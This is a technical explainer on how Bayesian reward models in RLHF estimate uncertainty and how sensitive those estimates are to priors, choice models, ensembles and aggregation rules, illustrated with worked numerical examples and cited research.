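# How sensitive Bayesian reward uncertainty is to modeling assumptions

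## Reward models that report their own uncertainty

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to a response, given the prompt. Developers train it on human judgments, usually comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use the scores to train a language model to produce responses that people would prefer. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

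Most reward models output a single number, with no indication of how far off it might be. Bayesian reward models and ensembles (groups of separately trained reward models) add an estimate of the error. Engineers use that estimate to steer a language model away from responses with uncertain scores, and to find the responses most worth asking people about. The estimate depends partly on the preference data and partly on assumptions made before looking at the data. If the assumptions have a large effect, two teams with identical data can get different uncertainty estimates and build systems that behave differently.

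### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give a typical piece of training data. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers it. The data contain that choice and no score, so getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

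P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the unknown reward, and σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way, and a wider gap brings the choice closer to certainty. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss over all comparisons:

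loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks the Ramaphosa answer is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks that answer and 1.31 if the annotator picks the Zuma answer. Training pushes the scores together in the second case harder than it pushes them apart in the first. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because only the gap enters the formula. As Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data can therefore identify differences in reward but not its absolute level.

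In practice, developers replace a pretrained language model's output layer with a "head" that turns the network's internal representation of the text (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B) into one score. When the head is linear and the network beneath it stays fixed, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two representations, which is simple enough for exact calculation.

### Optimizing the score, and optimizing it too far

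The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead, and developers usually add a charge for moving away from the starting policy π₀. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities over the new policy's responses. The objective is then

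maximize: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. When the penalty is added, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's weight, and then rescales. At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a response about 7 times more likely relative to the others; at β = 0.1, it makes the response about 22,000 times more likely. The boost is the same when the extra point comes from the reward model overrating the response.

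This leads to overoptimization, in which the policy's score keeps climbing while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without collecting enormous numbers of human labels. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose at first and later declined. For best-of-n, it followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = a/2b. (The standard KL formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, but later work showed that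 this is only an upper bound.) The KL penalty helped less than one might expect. In their runs it acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. After long training against a proxy reward model, a policy answered a request for an example of a generous company with a loop of phrases about integrity, compliance and quality. The proxy score was 7.1 and the gold score was −0.9. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that proxy-and-gold experiments cannot detect a mismatch between the labels and what people actually wanted, because the gold model is treated as the truth by definition.

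A reward model trained on more data can withstand more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. They prove, for a simplified setting in which true rewards are independent Gaussian draws, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Raising K far above log M therefore adds no further gain. Their experiments closely fit the predicted dependence on M, which is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

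### What a Bayesian reward model adds

A Bradley–Terry reward model outputs probabilities, but they don't measure how uncertain its scores are. The 0.73 in the example above is how often annotators would choose Ramaphosa if the scores were right. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy as replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores.

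Bayesian statistics computes such a distribution from a prior and a likelihood. The prior is a probability distribution over reward functions, or over the model's weights, that the analyst assumes before seeing any preferences. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices given a particular reward function, usually computed here with the Bradley–Terry model. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the distribution after seeing the data. For neural networks, the usual prior is a Gaussian centered on zero. Its inverse variance λ is called the prior precision, and a larger λ means a narrower prior.

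Suppose, as a toy case, that there are only two candidate reward functions, one that scores the Ramaphosa answer a point above the Zuma answer and one that scores it a point below. An analyst who starts at 50% for the function that favors Ramaphosa moves to 73% after observing one choice of Ramaphosa. An analyst who starts at 10% moves to only 23%. After ten such choices in a row, made by people choosing independently, both analysts are above 99.9% and their starting points hardly matter. But their beliefs about some other pair of responses, on which those ten choices have no bearing, are unchanged.

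The uncertainty in a posterior is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, which more data of the same kind would not remove. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, makes the same distinction. Labels for language models contain plenty of this randomness. Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects.

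A forecast of 50% can reflect different mixes of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If every plausible reward function rates the two responses equally, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of the plausible reward functions give the first response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, some of the uncertainty is epistemic. The variance of the label is 0.25 in both cases, but in the second, 0.16 of it is epistemic, and asking a few more people would help a lot.

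Which uncertainty counts as epistemic is a modeling decision. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness is in the person's choice, so all uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some other researchers assume that the reward itself is noisy, with a Gaussian spread that varies from response to response. Under that assumption, part of the spread would remain however many labels were collected.

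### Where the estimate comes from

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large neural network, so every practical method is a substitute, and three are common.

An ensemble is a set of reward models that engineers train separately, and the standard deviation of their scores serves as the uncertainty. The members differ in their random starting weights, and sometimes in the order or the sample of the training data. Because training many large models is expensive, teams often share one frozen network and train only several small heads on top of it. *RewardUQ* adds two terms to the loss for such heads. One pulls each head toward its own random starting point, which keeps the heads from becoming too alike. The other keeps scores near zero. This second term is needed because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so two heads can make the same prediction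 for every comparison while their scores differ by a constant, which would count as disagreement.

The Laplace approximation needs just one trained model. It finds the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the log-posterior curves there, and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature. The sharper the peak, the lower the uncertainty. A Bayesian last layer applies this to the linear head alone and treats the rest of the network as fixed. Yang and colleagues apply it to LoRA weights, a small set of parameters added to a large model to fine-tune it with less compute and memory. The prior precision λ appears explicitly in the resulting variance, so the prior's influence is easiest to trace in this method.

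Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. Engineers score the same response many times under different random masks and take the standard deviation of the scores. The version that *RewardUQ* tests bases the score on how much likelier the response is under a preference-trained policy than under the original one, so it has no separate reward head. It applies the masks just before the layer that predicts words. The method saves compute because it needs one network instead of many, but the spread depends on the dropout rate the engineer picks.

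### Two uses that pull in opposite directions

Write μ for the mean score of a response and s for its standard deviation. Conservatism, also called pessimism, replaces the score with a lower bound:

conservative reward = μ − k·s

The constant k sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Yang and colleagues use this formula and others in best-of-n sampling. The formula has many variants, and Hahami and colleagues show that each common one corresponds to a different assumption about the shape of the distribution.

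Exploration turns the sign around, because a response with an uncertain score is one from which people's answers can teach the most:

exploratory reward = μ + k·s

A popular alternative is to draw one reward function at random from the posterior and choose the response it scores highest. Uncertain responses are then chosen in proportion to the probability that they are the best. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses an ensemble of heads to help select which responses to compare. It reports matching ordinary RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels, although its simulated rater chooses by the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumes.

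Suppose response A has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and response B has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With k = 1, the conservative rewards are 0.5 for A and 1.4 for B, so a system that maximizes conservative reward picks B. The exploratory rewards are 3.5 and 1.8, so a system that maximizes exploratory reward picks A. If a narrower prior had reduced A's standard deviation to 0.3 and changed nothing else, A's conservative reward would be 1.7, and the first system would also pick A even though the preference labels were the same.

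### The assumptions behind the number

Five assumptions can move s in this way. The prior fixes how uncertain the model is before any data arrive. The model of human choice, normally Bradley–Terry, fixes how much each comparison counts as evidence, and it may be wrong about how people choose. The third assumption is about distributions, both whether the reward of a response follows a single Gaussian or something lopsided or double-peaked, and whether the annotators share one reward function or form a mixture of groups that want different things. The fourth applies to ensembles and concerns the source of diversity, since members that differ only in random seed may share the same mistakes. The last assumption is that the approximation is good enough. For example, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out of its Laplace calculation the weights that make near-ties count for more, because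 updating them would take too much computation.

A reward model's starting assumptions matter most when it scores responses unlike those in its training data. For familiar responses, thousands of comparisons can outweigh a poor assumption, but optimization moves the policy away from such responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this as distribution shift: annotators compare responses from the starting policy, and the policy's responses resemble those less and less as training goes on. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited labels for the original responses would not generally solve the problem, because the best fit to the old responses is usually not the best fit to the new ones. Ordinary validation can miss the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence*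 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that high accuracy on held-out preferences can coexist with systematic failure on some prompts or for a minority of raters. The comparisons are least informative about the responses of a strongly optimized policy, so the uncertainty reported for those responses can reflect little more than the prior, the random initialization or the approximation.

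## Calculations of how much uncertainty comes from the prior

For a linear reward head, a short calculation separates the uncertainty due to the data from the uncertainty due to the prior. The head gives a response the score θᵀz, where z is the fixed network's representation of the prompt and response and θ is a vector of weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the observed choice is σ(θᵀd), which depends on the comparison only through d, the representation of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

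With the Gaussian prior N(0, I/λ), the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

Σ log σ(θᵀd) − (λ/2)·‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all comparisons. At the peak the slope is zero, so Σ σ(−θᵀd)·d = λθ. Differentiating once more and reversing the sign gives the curvature:

H = Σ w·d·dᵀ + λI, with w = σ′(θᵀd) = σ(θᵀd)·σ(−θᵀd)

The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centered on the peak with covariance H⁻¹. Under it, the variance of a response's score is

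s² = zᵀH⁻¹z

and the variance of the difference between two scores follows from the same formula with z_A − z_B in place of z. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, compute H exactly for a head of about 512 parameters. They stop at the head because the size of H grows with the square of the number of parameters.

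The weight w is largest, at 0.25, when the predicted gap between the two responses is 0. It falls to about 0.10 at a gap of 2 and to less than 0.01 at a gap of 5. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) derives the same factor for a different Bayesian method and points out that it goes to zero as the gap grows. A comparison whose outcome is already predicted with near certainty therefore adds almost nothing to H.

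### Directions the comparisons never vary

Suppose that u is a unit vector orthogonal to every d in the data, so that no annotator has compared two responses that differ along u. Every data term in H gives zero when multiplied by u, so Hu = λu and the variance of the score along u is 1/λ, the variance of the prior. The exact posterior also has this variance along u, because the likelihood does not depend on that component of θ.

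Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the standard deviation along u from 3.2 to 31.6, and more comparisons of the same kind will not change either number. In a direction where the data contribute 100 to H, as 400 near-ties between responses one unit apart would, the variance is 1/(100 + λ), and the same change in λ raises the standard deviation by only about 0.05%.

Most responses have components of both kinds. If a_j is the data's contribution in the j-th principal direction of H and z_j is the component of z in that direction, then

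s² = Σ z_j² / (a_j + λ)

The prior dominates wherever a_j is well below λ. Each comparison adds information about at most one new direction, so a head with 4,096 features trained on 1,000 pairs has at least 3,096 directions in which the uncertainty comes entirely from the prior. Whether a given λ is large or small depends on how the network scales its features. A vector of 4,096 entries, each about 1 in size, has length 64. If it lay entirely in directions with no data, λ = 0.1 would give its score a standard deviation of about 200.

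In unseen directions, the posterior also keeps the prior's mean and shape. The usual Gaussian has mean zero, so an unfamiliar feature adds nothing to the expected score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Gamma distributions, which allow only non-negative values, so a feature absent from the data keeps a positive expected weight. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites earlier work that set four requirements for a Bradley–Terry prior, including that swapping the items' labels should make no difference. Independent Gaussians satisfy all four, while the Jeffreys prior, a common "uninformative" choice, and some mathematically convenient priors fail at least one. Such requirements narrow down the prior's shape but don't set the width of a Gaussian.

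### Ten wins out of ten

The data can also give information about a direction without determining the size of the effect. Suppose responses have one feature, such as the number of sources they cite, and θ is the reward for one more source. Annotators compare ten pairs of responses that differ by one source, and they pick the response with more sources every time. The likelihood is σ(θ)¹⁰, which rises toward 1 as θ grows, so without a prior the best-fitting θ is infinite.

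Statisticians call this complete separation. Some combination of the features predicts every observed choice correctly, so scaling up the weights always improves the fit. In the example, the ten choices make it very likely that annotators favor sources, but set no upper limit on the strength of that preference.

With a prior, the peak is finite and solves 10σ(−θ) = λθ. The table gives the peak and the Laplace standard deviation for two priors. It also includes a case where one of the ten comparisons goes the other way and a case with a hundred unanimous comparisons.

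| Comparisons won and lost | λ | Peak of θ | Standard deviation | Peak minus 2 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.65 | +0.3 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.01 | 5.25 | 4.01 | −2.8 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.60 | +0.03 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.01 | 2.17 | 1.04 | +0.10 |
| 100 and 0 | 1 | 3.36 | 0.49 | +2.4 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.01 | 7.23 | 3.48 | +0.3 |

The last column is the conservative reward for one more source, with k = 2. After ten unanimous choices, a system that maximizes this reward would add the source if λ = 1 and leave it out if λ = 0.01. The difference comes from the weight w. At θ = 5.25, the ten comparisons add only 0.05 to the curvature, whereas ten expected ties would add 2.5. A single dissenting choice determines the scale and brings the two conservative rewards to within 0.1 of each other, while ninety more unanimous choices leave them about 2 apart.

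The lower bound is negative partly because it is calculated as if the posterior were symmetric, when it is actually skewed. Integrating the exact posterior for λ = 0.01 numerically gives a mean of 9.76 and a standard deviation of 5.64, so the mean minus two standard deviations is still negative, at −1.5. Yet the exact probability that θ is below zero is only about 2 in 100,000, compared with 10% under the Laplace approximation. Using the 2.5th percentile of the exact posterior as the lower bound gives +2.3 for λ = 0.01 and +0.5 for λ = 1, so the wider prior now gives the higher bound. The choice of λ has a large effect either way, but which λ is more cautious depends on how the analyst calculates the bound.

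*RewardUQ* takes the shortcut of leaving out the weights w, which amounts to setting w = 1. For λ = 0.01, this reduces the standard deviation from 4.01 to about 0.32 and raises the lower bound from −2.8 to +4.6. The strength of the preference then appears well determined, even though the data have not determined it. *RewardUQ* also uses λ in two senses. The loss used to find the peak averages over the comparisons, while H sums over them, so with 62,000 comparisons the peak corresponds to a prior precision 62,000 times the one in H.

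### The free constant

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a Google study of reward model ensembles, that the constant Bradley–Terry data leave undetermined can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose three members of an ensemble score two responses to a prompt as (1, 0), (6, 5) and (−4, −5). They make identical predictions about which response people prefer, but the standard deviation of the first response's score across members is 5. The minimum and median scores are meaningless too, since they depend on the constant each member happened to learn.

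Their remedy, which *RewardUQ* adopted, is a penalty proportional to the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. In the example, it pulls all three members toward (0.5, −0.5). The penalty is unnecessary for models trained on absolute ratings, such as toxicity labels.

The same problem appears in the Laplace formula as a special case of the unseen direction. If the head has a constant term, or a feature that describes only the prompt, that feature is equal for both responses and its entry in d is always zero. A constant term therefore adds exactly 1/λ to the variance of every score, which can change the system's decision even when the responses stay the same. In the earlier example, response A had a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, B had a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the conservative choice with k = 1 was B. Adding a constant term with λ = 0.1 raises both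 variances by 10, so the standard deviations become 3.50 and 3.17, the conservative rewards become −1.50 and −1.57, and the system picks A.

One solution is to compute the uncertainty of differences between responses' rewards. Liu and colleagues describe how statistical methods for generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, can produce confidence intervals for these differences, called reward contrasts. If the system subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt before computing the variance, the constant cancels. It also cancels when two responses are compared if the system subtracts a multiple of the variance from each score, instead of a multiple of the standard deviation, because the constant's variance then lowers both scores by the same amount.

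### What plays the part of a prior in an ensemble

An ensemble has no λ in its uncertainty formula, but it still needs something to fix the spread in directions without data. For linear heads, this is the random initialization. Plain gradient descent changes θ only by adding multiples of the vectors d, so the component along an unseen direction u stays where it started. If the starting weights have standard deviation τ, the members' scores along u also have standard deviation τ, just as they would under a prior with λ = 1/τ². (Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate separately, break the exact equality.)

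Regularization can preserve or remove this spread. Ordinary weight decay pulls every member toward zero, so with enough training their components along u all shrink to zero and the ensemble shows no uncertainty there, even though it has no data. *RewardUQ* instead pulls each member toward its own starting point, which leaves the component along u unchanged. Randomized prior functions, which matter most in work on exploration, build on a similar idea.

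Early stopping acts as a prior on the size of the weights. In the example with ten wins, gradient descent from zero increases θ without limit, roughly with the logarithm of training time. It takes about 34 times as long to reach 5.25, the peak for λ = 0.01, as to reach 1.63, the peak for λ = 1. Stopping early therefore gives a score similar to that from a narrow prior.

An ensemble gives a much smaller uncertainty than the Laplace approximation, which gives a standard deviation of 4.0 for the same data. Members that start at different values of θ, with a standard deviation of 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.02 by the time they reach 5.25, because those that start low receive larger updates and catch up. Training each member on a different random resample of the comparisons would not increase this spread, since every resample of ten wins is again ten wins. The members can therefore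 give nearly the same strength for a preference even though the data would fit a much stronger one equally well.

Pretrained features also restrict the ensemble. If all members share one frozen network, none of them can represent a reward that depends on something missing from its features, so the ensemble in effect gives such rewards a prior probability of zero. Members that fine-tune their own copies of a pretrained model can change the features, but they all start from the same ones. In a LoRA ensemble, the usual initialization sets one of each adapter's two matrices to zero, so the adapted networks all start out identical to the pretrained network and any disagreement between them has to arise during training.

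Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For both summarization and dialogue, the 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But on new outputs, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best. When one model picked a winner, models from the same pretraining run rated it noticeably higher than models from other runs did. An ensemble built from a single pretraining run would have missed this extra disagreement between runs.

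*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal account of how averaging over an ensemble reduces the errors that members make independently but leaves the errors they share. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 1 and each of five members adds an independent error with a variance of 0.25. The members' scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.5, but the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1.02. Adding more members cannot bring this figure below 1, and the disagreement among members doesn't measure the shared error.

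### Laplace on LoRA adapters

LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) place an independent Gaussian prior with precision λ on every entry of A and B. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, fine-tunes the model in the normal way and then fits the Laplace approximation.

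The adapters for LLaMA2-7B have about 6 million parameters, so a full curvature matrix would have 36 trillion entries. The method treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then linearizes the network, assuming that small changes in the weights change the output in proportion to the gradient J. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) sets it out, the output has a Gaussian distribution with variance

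J(F + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ

where F is the approximate curvature from the data. This is the formula for a linear head with the gradient in place of the features. (The 2023 paper prints the wrong sign in front of λ in its covariance.) Yang and colleagues used this method in their 2024 work on reward models.

The reasoning about unseen directions therefore also applies to changes in the adapter weights that don't affect the training predictions, and there can be a great many of these. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, on 819 examples using 786,432 adapter parameters. Two ways of choosing λ gave values up to 30 times apart, yet λ multiplied by the average output variance agreed to within 10%. The variance was almost exactly proportional to 1/λ, even on test inputs from the same source as the training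 data, so the prior determined nearly all of its absolute size. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons would have more data per parameter, and this experiment does not show how much smaller the prior's share would be.

Changing the rank of an adapter while keeping λ fixed also changes the prior. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that, under the prior, the variance of the change in a weight matrix is proportional to 1/(rλ²), where r is the rank, because each entry comes from products of two random factors. After training, the linearized formula gives a variance proportional to 1/(rλ). To keep the variance constant as r grows, λ must fall as 1/√r in the first case and as 1/r in the second. On a news classification task, the best λ on validation data fell from 2,512 at rank 4 to 158 at rank 64.

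### Ways to choose λ

Engineers commonly choose λ in one of two ways. One is a validation search, in which they set aside some of the data and pick the λ whose predictions give the held-out labels the highest probability. The other is to maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. A very wide prior spreads its probability over many weights that predict badly, and a very narrow one excludes weights that predict well, so the best λ usually lies in between. *Laplace Redux* (2021), a paper on Laplace approximations for neural networks, calls marginal likelihood the more principled method and notes that it needs no validation data.

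Setting the derivative of the Laplace version to zero shows where its information comes from:

λ = γ / ‖θ‖², with γ = Σ a_j / (a_j + λ)

Here γ is roughly the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights more than the prior does. The method estimates the typical size of the weights in those directions and assumes that it is about the same in the others.

Choosing λ by maximizing marginal likelihood can fail under complete separation. For the ten unanimous choices, the exact marginal likelihood is 0.03 at λ = 1 and 0.39 at λ = 0.01, and it keeps rising toward 0.5 as λ approaches zero, so maximizing it would select an infinitely wide prior. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues report a related failure in real models. When they fine-tuned without a prior and maximized marginal likelihood afterwards, the resulting values of λ were orders of magnitude below their own estimate. With 64 examples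 of the news task, accuracy fell to 40%, compared with 86% for the same network without Bayesian averaging. They attribute the failure to the formula's assumption that the trained weights are the peak of the posterior under the λ being evaluated. When they included their estimated prior in the training loss, maximizing marginal likelihood gave values close to that estimate. However, Yang and colleagues (2023) chose λ by marginal likelihood after ordinary fine-tuning and greatly improved calibration on most of their question-answering tasks.

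Kuśmierczyk and colleagues propose a way to estimate λ before fine-tuning. They assume that one random change to the weights affects the labels of all examples. If so, the pretrained network's errors should be correlated between examples with similar gradients, and a wider prior implies a stronger correlation. They measure the correlation and solve for λ, which takes at most 40 seconds. The resulting predictions were better than those from marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples, though validation search did slightly better.

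All three methods have the same weakness when λ is meant to restrain a policy, because they use data from the training distribution, where λ may hardly matter. In the first worked example, λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 gave almost the same uncertainty in the well-covered direction, so held-out comparisons along that direction would be little help in choosing between them. In the unseen direction, which optimization might push the policy toward, the standard deviations differed by a factor of ten.

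Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could distinguish a task's own inputs from those of another task, and their results give the objection some support. On three sentiment tasks, their estimate of λ did this better than validation search in 30 of 34 runs, although validation search had given better in-distribution predictions. On the news task, validation search did slightly better. However, the tests score only the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, so they can miss changes in its scale. If a change in λ multiplied every standard deviation by ten, the score would stay the same, but a conservative reward μ − k·s would be very different.

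Engineers could also tune on unfamiliar data, and *Laplace Redux* cites work that does so. For reward models, this requires labeled examples of the kind of response that a future policy will produce, which engineers don't have before they train the policy. They could collect new comparisons as the policy changes, and these would also directly reduce the prior's influence.

Another reply is that a λ chosen on familiar data often helps on unfamiliar data too. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a model fine-tuned on elementary science questions. With the Laplace approximation, its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 6% on questions of the same kind and 26% on engineering questions, compared with 16% and 38% without it. The chosen λ helped on the unfamiliar questions, but the uncertainty it produced there was still far too small.

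An analyst can also recompute the lower bound for several values of λ instead of choosing one. For a linear head this takes little compute, because if the analyst holds the peak fixed, the principal directions of the data's curvature stay the same and only λ changes in the sum for s². Power-scaling applies a similar check to a posterior that the analyst has already fitted.

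## Calculations of how the assumed distribution changes the penalty

To compare responses, a conservative system has to reduce its beliefs about each one's reward to a single number. That number depends on the shape of those beliefs as well as their width, so two ensembles with the same mean and standard deviation can warrant very different penalties. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that shows how the shape affects the penalty. Their paper consists of derivations, with no training runs.

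### A penalty from an imaginary adversary

Let p be the distribution of a response's reward r, such as the spread of an ensemble's scores. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with another distribution Q to make the response look bad, but who pays a price of β per unit of KL divergence for the distortion. The pessimistic value is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

pessimistic value = minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p)

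To find the minimum, multiply the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β), which favors low rewards, and divide by C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] so that the probabilities again sum to 1. Call the result Q*. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log C + β × KL(Q ‖ Q*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, and

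pessimistic value = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If eight reward models in an ensemble of ten score a response at +1 and two score it at −3, the mean is 0.2. At β = 5, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 36%. This lowers the expected reward to −0.43, and the penalty for changing the weights adds 0.33, so the pessimistic value is −0.10. At β = 0.5, the penalty for the same change in weights is ten times smaller, so the adversary puts 99.9% of the weight on the two low scores and the value falls to −2.20.

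### The same uncertainty as a bonus

Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule that rewards uncertainty. The derivation starts from exp(r/β), the multiplier that the best policy under a KL penalty applies to each response's original probability. Up to a constant, one can read this multiplier as the probability that a response with reward r counts as a success. (The reading is only informal for a Gaussian, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a Gaussian reward has no upper limit.) If r is uncertain, the laws of probability say to average the multiplier over p. The average equals the multiplier for a certain reward of

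optimistic value = β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

For the ensemble of ten at β = 0.5, this is +0.89. The sign changes because the calculation conditions on success. If a response of uncertain quality turns out to be a success, its reward was probably high, so conditioning shifts belief toward the high scores. The adversary shifts it toward the low ones. A system that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty makes neither shift, because its objective is linear in r and so depends only on the mean of 0.2, however wide the spread.

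These three rules average the same multipliers in different ways. At β = 0.5, a score of +1 gives a multiplier of 7.4 and a score of −3 gives 0.0025. Over the ten members, the optimistic policy uses the arithmetic mean of 5.9, the expected reward gives the geometric mean of 1.5, and the pessimistic value gives the harmonic mean of 0.012. The optimistic policy's multiplier is therefore almost 500 times the pessimistic one's, with the same data and the same prior.

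### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Expanding the pessimistic value in powers of 1/β shows which features of the distribution matter:

pessimistic value = μ − s²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

Here κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is, and κ₄ measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. The optimistic value has the same terms with the signs of the s² and κ₄ terms reversed. A few very low scores make κ₃ negative, which lowers both values.

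When β is very large, the formula reduces to μ, which is mean aggregation and ignores disagreement. As β approaches zero, distortion is no longer penalized and the formula becomes worst-case aggregation, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble. That rule is appropriate if a single low score might be correct no matter how many members give higher ones. If p is Gaussian, every term after the s² term is zero and the value is exactly μ − s²/(2β). Earlier work on ensembles used the same penalty in the form μ − c·s² and tuned c freely.

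The Gaussian formula gives the same penalty to two ensembles with the same mean and variance, even if a few members score the response far below the rest in one and far above the rest in the other. The table compares the ensemble of ten with its mirror image, in which eight members score a response at −0.6 and two score it at +3.4. Both ensembles have a mean of 0.2 and a sample variance of 2.84.

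| β | Eight at +1, two at −3 | Eight at −0.6, two at +3.4 | Gaussian formula for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| 1 | −1.46 | −0.38 | −1.22 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −0.49 | −2.64 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −0.54 | −5.49 |

For the ensemble with two low scores, the Gaussian formula penalizes too little at β = 1 and β = 2 because it doesn't account for the skew. At β = 0.5 it penalizes too much. When β is below about 0.44, the formula gives a value lower than −3, the lowest score in the ensemble, so no reweighting of the members could produce it. Hahami and colleagues infer from the success of variance penalties in practice that real ensembles are probably fairly symmetric, with a single peak. This evidence is weak because the rules give nearly the same result at large β whatever the distribution's shape, and tuning c can hide a poor fit.

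A variance penalty is also more sensitive to the prior than a standard-deviation penalty. In a direction that the comparisons never vary, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies a variance penalty by 100, but a penalty of k standard deviations by only 10. The standard-deviation penalty arises when the adversary's KL divergence has a fixed limit instead of being penalized per unit. For a Gaussian, a limit of ρ gives μ − s√(2ρ), so k = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

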